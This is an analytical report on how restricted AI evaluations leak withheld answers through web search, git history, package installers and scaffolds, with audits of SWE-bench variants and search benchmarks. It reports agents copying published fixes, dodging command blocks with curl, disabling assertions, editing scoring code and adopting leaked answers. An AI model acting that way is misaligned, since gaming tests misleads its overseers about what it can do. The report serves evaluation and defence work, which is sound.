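# How tools, search and scaffolding leak withheld information in restricted AI evaluations

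## What restricted evaluations withhold and how it can come back

A restricted evaluation is a test of an AI system whose result is meaningful only if the system lacks certain information or abilities. School exams work the same way, but withholding information from AI systems is harder. Many of them can search the web, run programs and read files on the computer where the test takes place. Their developers have also trained them on much of the public internet, including old tests.

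The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked several models to repair real bugs in open-source software that the maintainers had already fixed in later versions. CAISI found that in two of 498 tasks, OpenAI's o3 model looked up the newer code and read the fix. The test counted these repairs as successes, although o3 had found a published fix and the evaluators wanted to know whether it could write one, as it would have to for a bug nobody has fixed yet.

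### The parts of a test

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next, and it answers questions by generating text in this way. On its own, it can draw on what it learned in training and on the text in its input. An agent is a language model working in a loop. The model writes an action, other software carries it out, the result goes back into the model's input, and the model chooses its next step.

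Agents act through tools, which are programs the model can call, such as a web search, a command line or a code interpreter. Retrieval means fetching documents and placing them in the model's input. On the web, this usually takes two operations, which *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) calls search and visit. A search returns ranked links with short snippets, which can reveal an answer before the agent opens any page. A visit opens a page and extracts what looks relevant.

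The scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, memory, tools and control loop. The sandbox is the closed-off computer environment in which an agent works. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, and the grader is the program that does the scoring. Benchmark results often list only the model, although an agent's score depends on both the model and the scaffold. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of AI institutes, lists scaffold design and sandbox set-up among the extra difficulties of testing agents.

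Evaluators have not settled on a common vocabulary for this. In its January 2026 draft guideline, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI was still asking the public which terms the field should standardize.

### What designers withhold

Restricted evaluations differ mainly in what they keep from the system.

| Withheld | Typical test | What the score should show | One way back in |
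|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Questions or bugs with known solutions | Whether the system can work out a solution | A published solution, or a file left on the test machine |
| Later events | Forecasts of events that have already happened | Foresight | A web page that someone edited after the event |
| A field of knowledge | Questions on a subject that developers removed from the model | Whether the removal worked | Documents in the model's input |
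| Labels | Predictions for data whose true categories only the organizers hold | Accuracy on unseen cases | Scores returned for repeated submissions |
| Outside help | Games or puzzles that the model should solve alone | The model's own skill | A scaffold that does part of the planning |

Tests that withhold later events rely on a cutoff date, and the model and its sources are supposed to contain no information from after that date. The rows overlap, since a forecasting question also has an answer to withhold. But that answer is widely reported in the news, so blocking the benchmark's own web page would do little to hide it. Outside help differs from the other rows because a program that computes good moves may give the model an ability it lacks without revealing any withheld information.

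### Channels and leaks

A channel is any route by which information can reach the tested system before or during the test. Channels include training data, the prompt, every tool, the files on the test machine, the scaffold's memory and whatever the grader sends back. A leak occurs when withheld information, or a usable clue to it, reaches the system through a channel the test's purpose does not allow.

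A channel exists whether or not any information passes through it. *AgentTell* (2026) makes a similar distinction for information flowing the other way, when a web-browsing agent's choices reveal a secret. In that paper, a leak is a property of a single session, while a channel is a property of the whole distribution of sessions. One choice that seems to reveal the secret does not establish a channel, because the agent might have a fixed preference and make that choice whatever the secret is. Similarly, one cannot tell from a correct test answer alone whether it came from skill, luck or a leak.

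A leak does not always change the score. An agent can open a page containing the solution and ignore it, or copy the solution and fail for some other reason. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) therefore checks separately whether the agent was exposed to the withheld information, whether it used that information during the run, and whether the leak affected the score. Its audit begins by reconstructing the intended task, the visible resources, the withheld information and the scoring rule, which is easier when the benchmark's designers have written them down.

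Evaluators have two main ways to gather this evidence. In transcript review, a person or another model reads the record of the tested model's actions to see how it reached its answer. This can show whether the tested model was exposed to the withheld information, and often whether it used that information. To estimate the effect on the score, evaluators can run the same test with the suspected channel available (an open run) and with it closed (a sealed run), then compare the scores.

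### A condition for a sealed test

Information theory offers a compact way to write down what "sealed" means. Let *W* be the withheld information, such as the correct answer. Let *X* be the permitted information, such as the question and any documents the designers chose to supply. Let *O* be everything that reaches the model, through all channels together. The condition is

I(W; O | X) = 0.

The letter *I* stands for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, and the bar means "given". In full,

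I(W; O | X) = H(W | X) − H(W | X, O),

where *H* measures uncertainty in bits. The formula takes the uncertainty about *W* that remains for someone who knows *X* and subtracts the uncertainty that remains once they have seen *O* as well. A result of zero means that, with the permitted information fixed, nothing reaching the model depends on the withheld information.

If a question has four options that look equally likely to anyone who has only the question, the uncertainty about the answer is two bits. A file name that rules out two of the options reveals one bit, and a web page that states the answer reveals both bits.

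Evaluators have to check channels jointly, because two channels that each reveal nothing can together reveal everything. For example, an encrypted answer file and its key reveal the answers only when a model has both. Processing a source cannot add information, so if a document collection contains nothing about *W* beyond what is in *X*, a summarizer or ranking program that works only from that collection cannot reveal more about *W*. Checking the collection is then enough, unless someone who knew the answers wrote the program.

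### Why zero is too strict

Many good tests violate this condition on purpose. For example, an agent may have to discover the hidden rule of a simulated world by running experiments in it, which is possible only if the simulator's outputs depend on the rule. A programming test that reports "pass" or "fail" after each attempt likewise reveals something about the hidden checks.

Computer security has the same difficulty with noninterference, the requirement that secret data have no effect on anything an outsider can observe. Useful systems routinely violate it. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, give the example of a password checker, where an attacker learns even from a failed login that one string is not the password. They classify policies for deliberate release by what information is released, who releases it, where in the system and when. An evaluation design can specify the same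 things. It might permit a verdict but not the expected output, let the agent choose what to submit, release the verdict only through the grader, not through a log file, and cap the number of attempts.

The condition then needs one more term. Write *R* for the replies that the design permits, together with the queries that prompted them, and require

I(W; O | X, R) = 0.

Nothing else that reaches the model may add to what the permitted replies reveal about the withheld information. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a similar rule for computer programs, called delimited release, which requires that an observer be unable to tell apart two secrets that would produce the same permitted outputs. In a programming test, a bare "fail" meets this requirement, but an error message that prints the value the hidden check expected violates it unless the designers meant to permit such messages.

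Small permitted releases add up, so writing *R* down does not make it harmless. Sabelfeld and Sands imagine a shop that may reveal at most four digits of a credit card number per purchase. If the policy leaves open who picks the digits, an attacker can request different digits with each purchase and collect the whole number. In a test, each yes-or-no reply carries at most one bit, but twenty replies can be enough to single out one possibility among about a million, so a design that permits unlimited feedback may reveal the entire answer.

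The formula can also miss leaks. A mathematical problem determines its own answer, so once *X* is given, there is strictly speaking no uncertainty left about *W*, and the mutual information is zero even if the agent downloads the published solution. Mutual information doesn't account for the work of getting from the question to the answer, which is what the test is meant to measure. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that delimited release has a similar gap, since a program allowed to release a reversibly scrambled secret can then release the secret itself and still count as secure.

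So the formula suits forecasts, hidden labels and randomly chosen secrets, where the permitted information doesn't determine the answer. For mathematics and much of programming, the designers must also specify which work the system has to do itself. Anything that does this work for the system is a leak, whatever the value of *I*.

### Leaks, contaminated training and fooled graders

A leak during a test is easy to confuse with two other ways a score can mislead. In CAISI's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman distinguish solution contamination, in which a model accesses information that improperly reveals a task's solution, from grader gaming, in which it exploits a gap in the automated scoring to score highly without doing what the task intended.

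CAISI's logs contain examples of grader gaming. OpenAI's o4-mini disabled an assertion (a line that stops a program when something is wrong) instead of fixing the bug that made it fail. On a set of tasks about known security flaws, some models never used the flaw and instead flooded the target server until it stopped responding, which was the effect the grader checked for. Hamin and Edelman put such cases at no less than 4.8 percent of the logs for that benchmark. Hiding the answers better would not have helped, because the models did not receive any secret information in these cases.

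Grader gaming and leaks can occur in the same run. NIST's *Background* to the CAISI work cites the evaluation organization METR, which saw models modify the scoring code and also obtain an answer used to check their work. Changing the scoring code is grader gaming, while reading the stored answer is a leak, even though the answer came from the grader's own files.

Training contamination means that a model's training data included test material. It happens before the test, whereas solution contamination happens during it, so the two need different remedies. As CAISI notes, an agent can look up the solution to a task that is newer than the model, so new questions protect against memorized answers but not against searches. Cutting the internet connection stops searches but doesn't remove memorized answers. Search-time contamination occurs when a search during the test returns material derived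 from the test itself. Solutions can also leak without a network. CAISI once found that agents had discovered a solution in a configuration file included in the test environment by mistake.

Leaked information can invalidate a score whether or not the model meant to cheat. NIST holds that a measurement's validity depends on what the evaluator intended, not on what the model understood. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope or against its rules, taken to reach a goal by a shortcut. That definition is sensible for predicting how a model will behave once in use, and AISI reports that every model it tested for such behavior attempted it. But it is too narrow for judging whether a score is valid. If a scaffold pastes the answer into the prompt, the score is invalid even though the model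 has done nothing out of scope.

### The older problem of data leakage

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers knew about leaks long before there were AI agents. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman et al., 2012) defined leakage as the introduction of information about the target of a prediction that should not be legitimately available. It proposed avoiding leakage by strictly separating the data a model learns from and the data it has to predict. Some of its evidence came from public competitions, such as a 2011 contest to predict links in a social network. A team including the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan won that contest by identifying users in the anonymized data.

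*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected reviews from 17 fields that together identified 294 papers affected by leakage. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. Both figures count only known cases, so we can infer little from them about how common leakage is overall.

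Two of the types of leakage that Kapoor and Narayanan describe closely resemble leaks in tests of AI agents. One is the use of an illegitimate feature, as when a model that predicted high blood pressure had access to whether the patient was taking drugs for it. The other is temporal leakage, in which a model learns from data later than the events it has to predict. Their case study examined several papers reporting that complex machine-learning models predicted the outbreak of civil war far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leaks, the complex models did not perform substantively better.

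In most of these studies, a researcher let the information in, for instance by processing training and test data together, and the model did nothing to obtain it. An agent can retrieve the information itself or write the faulty analysis. *LeakBench* (2026) examines the latter case by auditing agents that write code for clinical prediction models and comparing their apparent scores with leakage-free scores. As in 2012, somebody still has to decide what information is legitimate. Kapoor and Narayanan offer no general rule, advising only that researchers state which features are suitable and justify the choice with knowledge of the field.

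### Errors in both directions

Leaks usually make a system look more capable than it is. They can also distort comparisons between models. NIST observes that a loophole only some models use penalizes those that follow the intent of the instructions more closely.

A test that closes every channel can also mislead when the question is whether a model is safe. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models lacked this knowledge and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore it. However, they could still use such information when it appeared in their input, as it would if someone attached a search tool. A test without tools correctly measures what these models remember, but using its result to judge what a person could do with the model and a search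 engine would overestimate how safe the model is.

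## Bug-fixing tests whose fixes are already published

SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark on which CAISI found o3 reading a published fix, belongs to a family of tests in which an agent must fix a bug from an open-source project. Programmers have already fixed all of these bugs in public, so the answer is always on the internet, and copies can also end up on the test machine.

### How the tests are built

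An open-source project keeps its code in a repository, which stores the files and a record of past changes. On GitHub, which hosts many repositories, users report bugs by opening issues. Programmers submit fixes as pull requests, and the maintainers merge the ones they accept into the code. SWE-bench pairs issues with the changes that resolved them. The original version has 2,294 pairs from 12 Python repositories, according to *UTBoost* (2025). An agent's patch, or set of code changes, has to pass tests that fail on the broken code and pass once the bug is fixed. It also has to pass tests that already passed on the broken code, which show whether the patch has damaged anything else.

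OpenAI later had 93 professional developers check whether the issue descriptions were clear enough and the tests fair. It released 500 tasks that passed this check as SWE-bench Verified. According to the research organization Epoch AI, a model receives the repository as it stood before the fix was merged and the title and body of the issue. The withheld information is the real fix, which evaluators call the gold patch, and the tests that decide the score.

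SWE-bench Multilingual covers repositories in several programming languages. SWE-Bench Pro requires larger repairs, often to several files. The paper *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) described the benchmark as resistant to contamination and reported that Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, among the best models at the time, solved 23 percent of its tasks, compared with more than 70 percent on SWE-bench Verified.

### Solutions in the issue text

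People who report a bug sometimes include the fix in their report. In 2024, researchers manually reviewed the tasks solved by SWE-Agent, a scaffold that topped the SWE-bench leaderboard when running GPT-4. They compared its patches with the real pull requests and found that some of the bug reports contained the solution.

A sandbox can't prevent leaks through the issue text, because the agent is meant to read it. The designers have to rewrite the task or drop it. The check that produced Verified mostly tested whether descriptions specified enough, which doesn't catch those that specify too much.

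### Later commits in the repository

Git, the program that records a repository's history, stores each saved state of the project as a commit. To set up a task, evaluators copy the repository into a container (a packaged environment in which the agent works) and return it to the commit before the fix. This changes the visible files but leaves the later commits in a hidden folder called .git, so an agent that runs "git log --all" may see the fix listed. Removing the branch names and tags that point to the later commits hides them from that command, but other commands can still find them until git's own cleanup deletes them from the disk.

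In 2025 Jacob Kahn of Meta reported on SWE-bench's GitHub page that agents were using this loophole. One agent, working on an old version of the testing tool pytest, noted that later versions had already fixed the bug and set out to apply the same fix. The maintainers replied that the loophole was an ordinary bug in their set-up. They had written code to hide the later history and had believed it was sufficient. They said the loophole had affected a tiny fraction of runs, although they had so far made only a quick search and had no automatic way to check old runs. They then released new containers without the later commits. Epoch AI similarly removes all history after the date of the issue in its own runs, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

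Two other checks fit the maintainers' view that the problem was small at the time. CAISI searched its logs and found that Claude Opus 4 had looked at some later commits, but never at the fix for the bug it was working on. SWE-bench maintainers compared submitted patches with the real ones and found exact matches in 6.7 percent of Verified tasks on average, excluding one outlier submission. The outlier matched in 78.7 percent of cases, apparently because its file included more than 1,700 extra entries that were probably the real patches, uploaded by mistake. On the 500 tasks that counted, its rate was about 3 percent.

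Exact matching is a weak test for copying, though, because an agent can read the fix and write it slightly differently, and two programmers can independently write the same one-line fix.

Deleting only later commits may leave useful hints in the earlier history. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent repairing a security flaw in bluemonday, a program that cleans web text. The description called the flaw a regression, meaning something that once worked had broken again. The agent searched the full history for the original issue number, found a commit with the change it needed, and followed it almost line for line. Its final message mentioned the fix pattern "used before". If that commit did come before the bug, a human maintainer could have done the same, and whether the agent cheated depends on what the test is for. The benchmark's normal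 set-up replaces the whole history with a single commit, so the question doesn't arise.

### Newer packages and the merged fix on the web

Agents often need the internet to install software that a project depends on, so CAISI left it on when collecting its SWE-bench Verified logs. CAISI found two successful lookups by o3 in 498 tasks and none by the other models it checked, which were GPT-5, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1-0528. Each model had one attempt per task. CAISI warned that its search tool could miss cases.

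Models can get the newer code by reading it on GitHub or by using pip, Python's package installer, to download the latest version of the library they are repairing. Pip is harder to block because it is a legitimate tool for the task. In some runs, o3 also tried to make the tests use a newer installed version of the library instead of the code it was supposed to fix, but this never worked.

### Cursor's audit

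Cursor, a company that sells coding agents, found far more retrieval in 2026. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes Cursor's audit of 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-Bench Pro. Cursor gave a second model the problem statement and the full record of the agent's actions, and had it judge whether the agent had retrieved the known answer. The second model classified 63 percent of the successful repairs as retrieved. It was not told whether the patch had passed, which matters because an auditor with that information might be more likely to flag successful runs.

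In 57 percent of the runs, the agent found the merged pull request or the corrected file online and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9 percent, it took the fix from the repository's history. One agent found a copy of the benchmark that displayed both the hidden tests and the gold patch. Another obtained hidden test files and wrote the expected error message directly into its code.

An agent can also learn that a fix exists without seeing it. On a Multilingual task about jq, a program for processing data, the agent tried to reproduce a bug from 2019 with the copy of jq installed in its container. The container had been built after the bug was fixed, so the bug didn't appear. The agent concluded that someone had already fixed it and went looking for the fix.

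Cursor then built a sealed version of the test. It deleted the .git folder before the agent started, replaced it with a new repository containing a single commit, and restored the original only for scoring. It also blocked network access except to a list of package registries, the servers that installers download software from. On Pro, Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1 percent in the open run to 73.0 percent in the sealed one. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 percent. The older Opus 4.6 fell by less than one point.

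The differences on Multilingual were smaller. The labels in brackets are settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Model | Open run, % | Sealed run, % | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16 | 82.03 | 9.1 |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80 | 80.47 | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15 | 71.60 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00 | 75.20 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80 | 74.40 | 3.4 |
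| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33 | 76.06 | 0.3 |

Sealing the channels changes how the models compare, as well as their scores. Composer 2.5 led Opus 4.6 by almost three points in the open run but trailed it by more than four in the sealed run. Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank from about 15 points in the open run to 6 in the sealed run, so more than half of the apparent progress between the two versions disappeared.

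Cursor has a commercial interest in how people measure coding agents, and Jain recommends private benchmarks such as the company's own CursorBench. But Cursor's own model had the largest drop on Pro, a result that doesn't serve that interest. A more important limitation is that Cursor still used container images from before SWE-bench's maintainers removed the later commits. Someone using the current images would probably find less retrieval from history, though the web would be just as accessible.

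The sealed run isn't a perfect measure of unaided skill either, because it removes documentation, web pages that the issue links to, and the project's earlier history, all of which a programmer would normally use. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) bars web fetching in its evaluations, while acknowledging that some issues link to pages or images. It also bars the commands "git log" and "git show". If a scaffold can't disable them, any successful run that used either one counts as a failure, even if the agent saw nothing useful.

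Some leaks may also remain in Cursor's sealed run, because the package registries stayed open. o3 used an installer, among other tools, to get newer code, and Jain doesn't mention a rule against downloading a later version of the package under repair.

### How often an agent looked and how much it gained

The two headline figures for Opus 4.8 Max on Pro seem hard to reconcile. It solved 87.1 percent of the tasks in the open run and retrieved the fix in 63 percent of those successes. Since

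0.63 × 87.1 ≈ 54.9,

retrieved fixes account for about 55 of the 87 points. If the agent could not have solved any of those tasks by itself, sealing would have brought its score down to about 32. Its score fell only to 73.

The simplest explanation is that the agent could have solved most of these tasks anyway. If sealing changed the outcome only on tasks the agent had solved after retrieving the fix, then it lost 14.1 of the 54.9 points from those tasks and kept the other 40.8. It would therefore have solved about three quarters of them without the published fix.

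That assumption is unlikely to hold exactly. Agents don't solve the same tasks every time, and the sealed run may have included some lucky successes on tasks that the open run had failed. In the extreme case, the sealed agent would have solved every task outside the retrieved group. Those tasks make up 100 − 54.9 = 45.1 points, so the remaining 73.0 − 45.1 = 27.9 points would have come from the retrieved group, and the agent would still have solved just over half of that group. If sealing instead made the agent fail some tasks that it had solved honestly in the open run, for example because it could no longer read documentation, it must have solved more than three quarters of the retrieved group.

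So "most" is still accurate even in the extreme case, as long as the 63 percent and 87.1 percent figures are for the same runs, both scores cover the same tasks, and the auditor classified the runs correctly. There are as many audited runs as public Pro tasks, which suggests one run per task.

How often an agent looks up answers therefore doesn't show how much its score gains from them. An agent that copies the fix for an easy bug it could have fixed anyway saves some work but gains no points. The 63 percent is the relevant figure for judging the agent's habits, while the 14 points are a better estimate for correcting its score, subject to the reservations above about what sealing removes and what it leaves open.

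Even in sealed runs, an agent may succeed by remembering the fix from training instead of working it out. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tested this on Verified by revealing each issue to a model piece by piece, before the model had any access to the repository. Every model tested showed clear signs of remembering more than 65 percent of the tasks, and could recall parts of the patch or the tests for more than 18 percent. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives memorization as a reason for abandoning the benchmark. All the frontier models OpenAI tested could reproduce the gold patch or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. These results are for Verified, and the share of sealed successes that come from memory could be quite different on Pro.

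### The same model, different gaps

In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues at Amazon Web Services (2026) measured both quantities on Pro with the internet switched off, which left the repository's history as the main channel for leaks. They compared the public containers with copies from which they had removed the later commits. Unlike Cursor, they kept the history up to the starting point, so an agent could still see how the code had developed.

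Opus 4.6 dropped 6.9 points, from 57.45 to 50.58 percent, yet it had displayed the exact commit containing the gold patch and then solved the task in only 4.7 percent of tasks. GPT-5.4 did this in 5.3 percent of tasks but lost only 3.3 points. Gupta and colleagues call the two measures "related but not interchangeable". Their count of these cases misses agents that found the fix another way, such as through a neighboring commit, and includes agents that would have solved the task anyway.

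Their result for Opus 4.6 conflicts with Cursor's. In Cursor's test, the same model lost less than a point on the same benchmark, even though sealing also blocked web access. The two teams used different scaffolds and prompts, which may explain much of the difference. Jain notes that the model tried to find the fix more often when Cursor told it to keep working without stopping.

Gupta and colleagues tested the effect of prompts directly by telling four open-weight Qwen models to inspect a file's history before editing it. With this instruction, Qwen3.5 27B's score in the uncleaned containers rose from 47.4 to 55.5 percent, and the estimated contribution from leaked commits rose from about zero to nearly 12 points. A small gap between the open and sealed runs therefore shows only that a particular model made little use of the leaked history with a particular prompt, because a different prompt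 can make the model use it more.

### Agents that look for another route

Another model in that experiment, Qwen3-Coder-Next, benefited without special instructions. Its score fell from 57.8 percent in the public containers to 43.4 percent in the cleaned ones, close to the 42.7 percent that its developers, the Qwen team at Alibaba, had published after taking similar precautions.

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how agents came to look up published fixes during reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when its patch passes the tests. The developers knew about the repository-history leak and had removed the branches, the tags and the saved addresses of the online copies. Later in training, the agents began trying to reconnect their local repository to GitHub, download a fresh copy, or fetch the history with general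 download programs such as curl. The reward was the same whether an agent worked out a repair or found one, so each successful lookup reinforced the behavior.

The Qwen team didn't want to shut off the network completely, because agents need it to install packages and read documentation. Instead, it added a rule that blocks any command containing both a repository link and a word associated with network access, such as "git" or "curl", and returns a message that the action is prohibited. After inspecting records by hand, the team reported that the rule had effectively eliminated the behavior. But the rule matches only certain ways of writing a command, so it might not stop an agent from installing a newer version of a package and reading its source.

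The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes the same problem at another developer. It tracks commands for inspecting git history while Qwen3-32B was trained in uncleaned containers, and shows that the model tended to look at future commits. In response, the MiMo team cleaned its training containers and moved to the newest SWE-bench images for evaluation. A leak in a training environment can affect later tests that have no such leak, because the model may have learned to search for the fix. In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), Gui found that nearly every model still searched for the fix when the history was pruned and the network closed, mostly on hard tasks, though Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did.

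Telling agents not to look up fixes seems to help. *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026) examined three open-weight models on SWE-bench Multilingual and a newer benchmark called DeepSWE. When instructed to construct original solutions, the models used git history, published code and remembered fixes far less, with little loss in their ability to solve the tasks. This is further evidence that many of the lookups weren't needed for success. The study still treats such instructions as an addition to a sealed environment, because an agent can ignore them.

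### The DeepSWE dispute

Datacurve, a company that sells coding data to AI developers, built DeepSWE to avoid published fixes. According to Epoch AI, its designers wrote 113 new tasks for 91 open-source repositories and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so there is no merged fix to find on the web. Agents also work without internet access.

When Datacurve released the benchmark in May 2026, it also criticized SWE-Bench Pro. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported that Pro's containers included the full git history, and that Datacurve had marked more than 12 percent of the Pro runs it reviewed for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 as cheating. A summary of a Datacurve talk by AI Engineer (2026), a conference organizer, gives higher figures for Opus models' attempts to recover fixes from history, 25 percent for Opus 4.6 and 18 percent for Opus 4.7, along with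 about 1 percent for Gemini models and none for GPT models. According to the summary, these attempts may not have succeeded, and it doesn't give the number of runs. The zero for GPT models differs from Gupta and colleagues' finding that GPT-5.4 opened the gold-patch commit more often than any other model in their main comparison.

A leak also affected at least some of DeepSWE's reported results. *The benchmark that caught itself*, a secondary account by Mentat, reports that testers withdrew very low scores for one competing model after admitting that they had added the acceptance tests to the repository before the agent started, "allowing the model to see the acceptance tests". Seeing the tests should make a task easier, so the leak probably doesn't explain the low scores. Mentat also describes other problems with the results, including routing errors and unequal model settings.

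If the account is right, the mistake was in how the testers ran the benchmark. Datacurve's published task files include instructions to apply the tests only at grading time and to keep the reference solution away from the agent. Anyone who checked only those files would have concluded that the tests were hidden.

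## Web-search tests that turn up their own answers

The published answer in a bug-fixing test is a by-product of programmers' ordinary work, but evaluators usually publish the answers to question-and-answer benchmarks so that others can check them and compare models on the same questions. A model with a search tool can then find those answers during the test.

Many question sets are on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share models and datasets. In *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs*, Kirgis (2025) describes a run from Princeton University's records in which a Hugging Face dataset appeared in Claude Sonnet 3.7's search results, and the model went to the benchmark's page and found the answer.

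Turning off search removes both leaked answers and legitimate evidence, so the resulting drop in score doesn't show how much the leaks matter. On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, Grok 4 scored 25.4 percent by itself and 38.6 percent with web access. The 13-point difference could come from leaked answers, legitimate evidence or both.

### Scale AI's study

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, tried to separate the two in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. They introduced the term search-time contamination and limited it to material derived from the benchmark itself.

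They tested three search agents from Perplexity: Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research. Perplexity lets customers block websites, permit only certain ones, or filter pages by date, so they could close one channel at a time. They used three benchmarks that were not designed to test searching: HLE, SimpleQA (4,326 short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions, which each agent answered four times).

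Han and colleagues recorded every source the agents retrieved and checked those sources for copies of the benchmarks on Hugging Face. They found copies for about 3.4 percent of HLE questions with each of the three agents, for 1.0 to 1.2 percent of SimpleQA questions, and in 1.9 to 4.2 percent of GPQA runs. In one record, an agent compared its answer with the one in a copy of HLE and switched to the copy's.

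The detection method flagged any address that contained "huggingface" and the benchmark's name. For HLE, it looked for the letters "hle", so a Hugging Face dataset with "athletes" in its address would also have matched. The method missed copies on other sites and didn't check whether a flagged page contained the question being asked.

On HLE, Sonar Pro's accuracy was over 10 points higher on the flagged questions than on the rest, and Sonar Deep Research's was 20 points higher. But the flagged questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues reran those questions with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15 percent. The rerun also showed an effect for Sonar Deep Research on GPQA, where the first comparison had shown no benefit from the leaks.

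If the 15 percent means percentage points, the effect on the whole HLE score is roughly

0.034 × 15 ≈ 0.5 points.

That is too little to change most conclusions about a model, but developers compete over small margins on HLE. Han and colleagues mention that o3 led o4-mini by only 2.2 points.

Hugging Face was probably not the only source of leaks. Blocking it lowered overall scores only slightly, and most of the benefit of searching remained. When Han and colleagues limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA were lower than in the open run, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research on HLE. So later pages had helped, and some may have copied or discussed the questions. But others may have contained newer knowledge, and the date filter can miss pages without date information, so this result is only weak evidence of further leaks.

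The rates also depend on the search tool. Han and colleagues tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with those companies' own search tools and found that the agents almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link. The researchers suspect that several of these tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

### Three grades of leak

A page about a benchmark may list the questions without the answers, while the answers may be on a forum that a check for Hugging Face would never flag. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, from June 2026, therefore distinguishes three grades of leak:

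- In benchmark metadata leakage, the search results include an address that points to benchmark material, whether or not the agent opens it.
- In question-context leakage, a retrieved page contains the wording of the question or the passage it came from, without the answer.
- In explicit answer leakage, a retrieved page contains both the question and its correct answer.

The study detects metadata leaks by matching addresses against a list. It measures leaks of question context by dividing the length of the longest passage shared by the page and the question by the length of the question. It counts an explicit answer leak only if a judge model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, finds long verbatim passages of the question with the correct answer attached, so a similar question about a patient of a different age doesn't count. On 160 questions that human reviewers also checked, the judge raised no false alarms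 and found 83 percent of the leaks the reviewers found. On another benchmark, reviewers confirmed about 95 percent of the judge's detections.

This approach also catches some leaks that fall outside Han and colleagues' definition. If a benchmark question came from an exam-preparation site, the site's page reveals the answer just as completely, even though it isn't derived from the benchmark.

The main experiments tested Tongyi Deep Research, an agent whose searches and intermediate steps are fully visible, on six medical and scientific benchmarks. HLE-149 contains 149 biology and chemistry questions from HLE that reviewers had checked for errors.

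| Benchmark | Questions | Explicit answer found, % of questions | Score with search off, % | Score with search on, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7 | 89.00 | 91.28 |
| MMLU (medical) | 544 | 7.7 | 91.96 | 94.86 |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3 | 72.47 | 87.34 |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9 | 28.45 | 40.61 |
| HLE-149 | 149 | 2.0 | 15.44 | 24.83 |
| Medbullets5op | 298 | 3.0 | 73.15 | 76.17 |

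The study's main finding is that leaks can inflate scores by up to 4 percent, with HLE as the extreme case. This figure appears to be the difference between the agent's full score on HLE-149, 24.83 percent, and its score on the questions without a metadata leak, 20.78 percent. It is probably too high. The agent found an explicit answer for only three of the 149 questions, so these leaks added at most about two points. The list of suspicious addresses is also very broad, including all of GitHub and any address containing "test" or "question". On two of the six benchmarks, the agent did worse on questions with a metadata leak.

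MedMCQA allows a better estimate, because the agent found explicit answers to about 500 of its questions. The agent got about 95 percent of those right, compared with about 85 percent of the others. If both groups were equally difficult, the leaks account for around 2.5 of the 15 points the agent gained from searching.

The study also examines when the agent arrives at a correct answer, using a Cox model, which medical researchers use to study patients' survival. The rate at which the agent reaches a correct answer at turn *t*, if it has not done so already, is

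h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁(t) + β₂x₂(t) + β₃x₃(t)).

Here h₀ is the rate without any leak. Each *x* stands for one grade of leak and changes from 0 to 1 once such a leak has occurred, which multiplies the rate by exp(β). For explicit answers, this factor was between 2.2 and 8.9. The highest value was for HLE-149, where only five turns contained such a leak, so the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 2.5 to 32. For metadata leaks, the factor was below 1 on five of the six benchmarks, possibly because a stuck agent searches more widely and so comes across more benchmark pages.

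Even explicit answers sometimes misled the agent for a turn or two before it corrected itself, because some websites listed the answer options in a different order.

Commercial agents also found leaked answers. Gemini Deep Research opened a page with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 97 percent with search off and 99 percent with search on. As with published bug fixes, an agent may find many answers it didn't need, and leaks can't raise a score much when it is already close to 100 percent without search.

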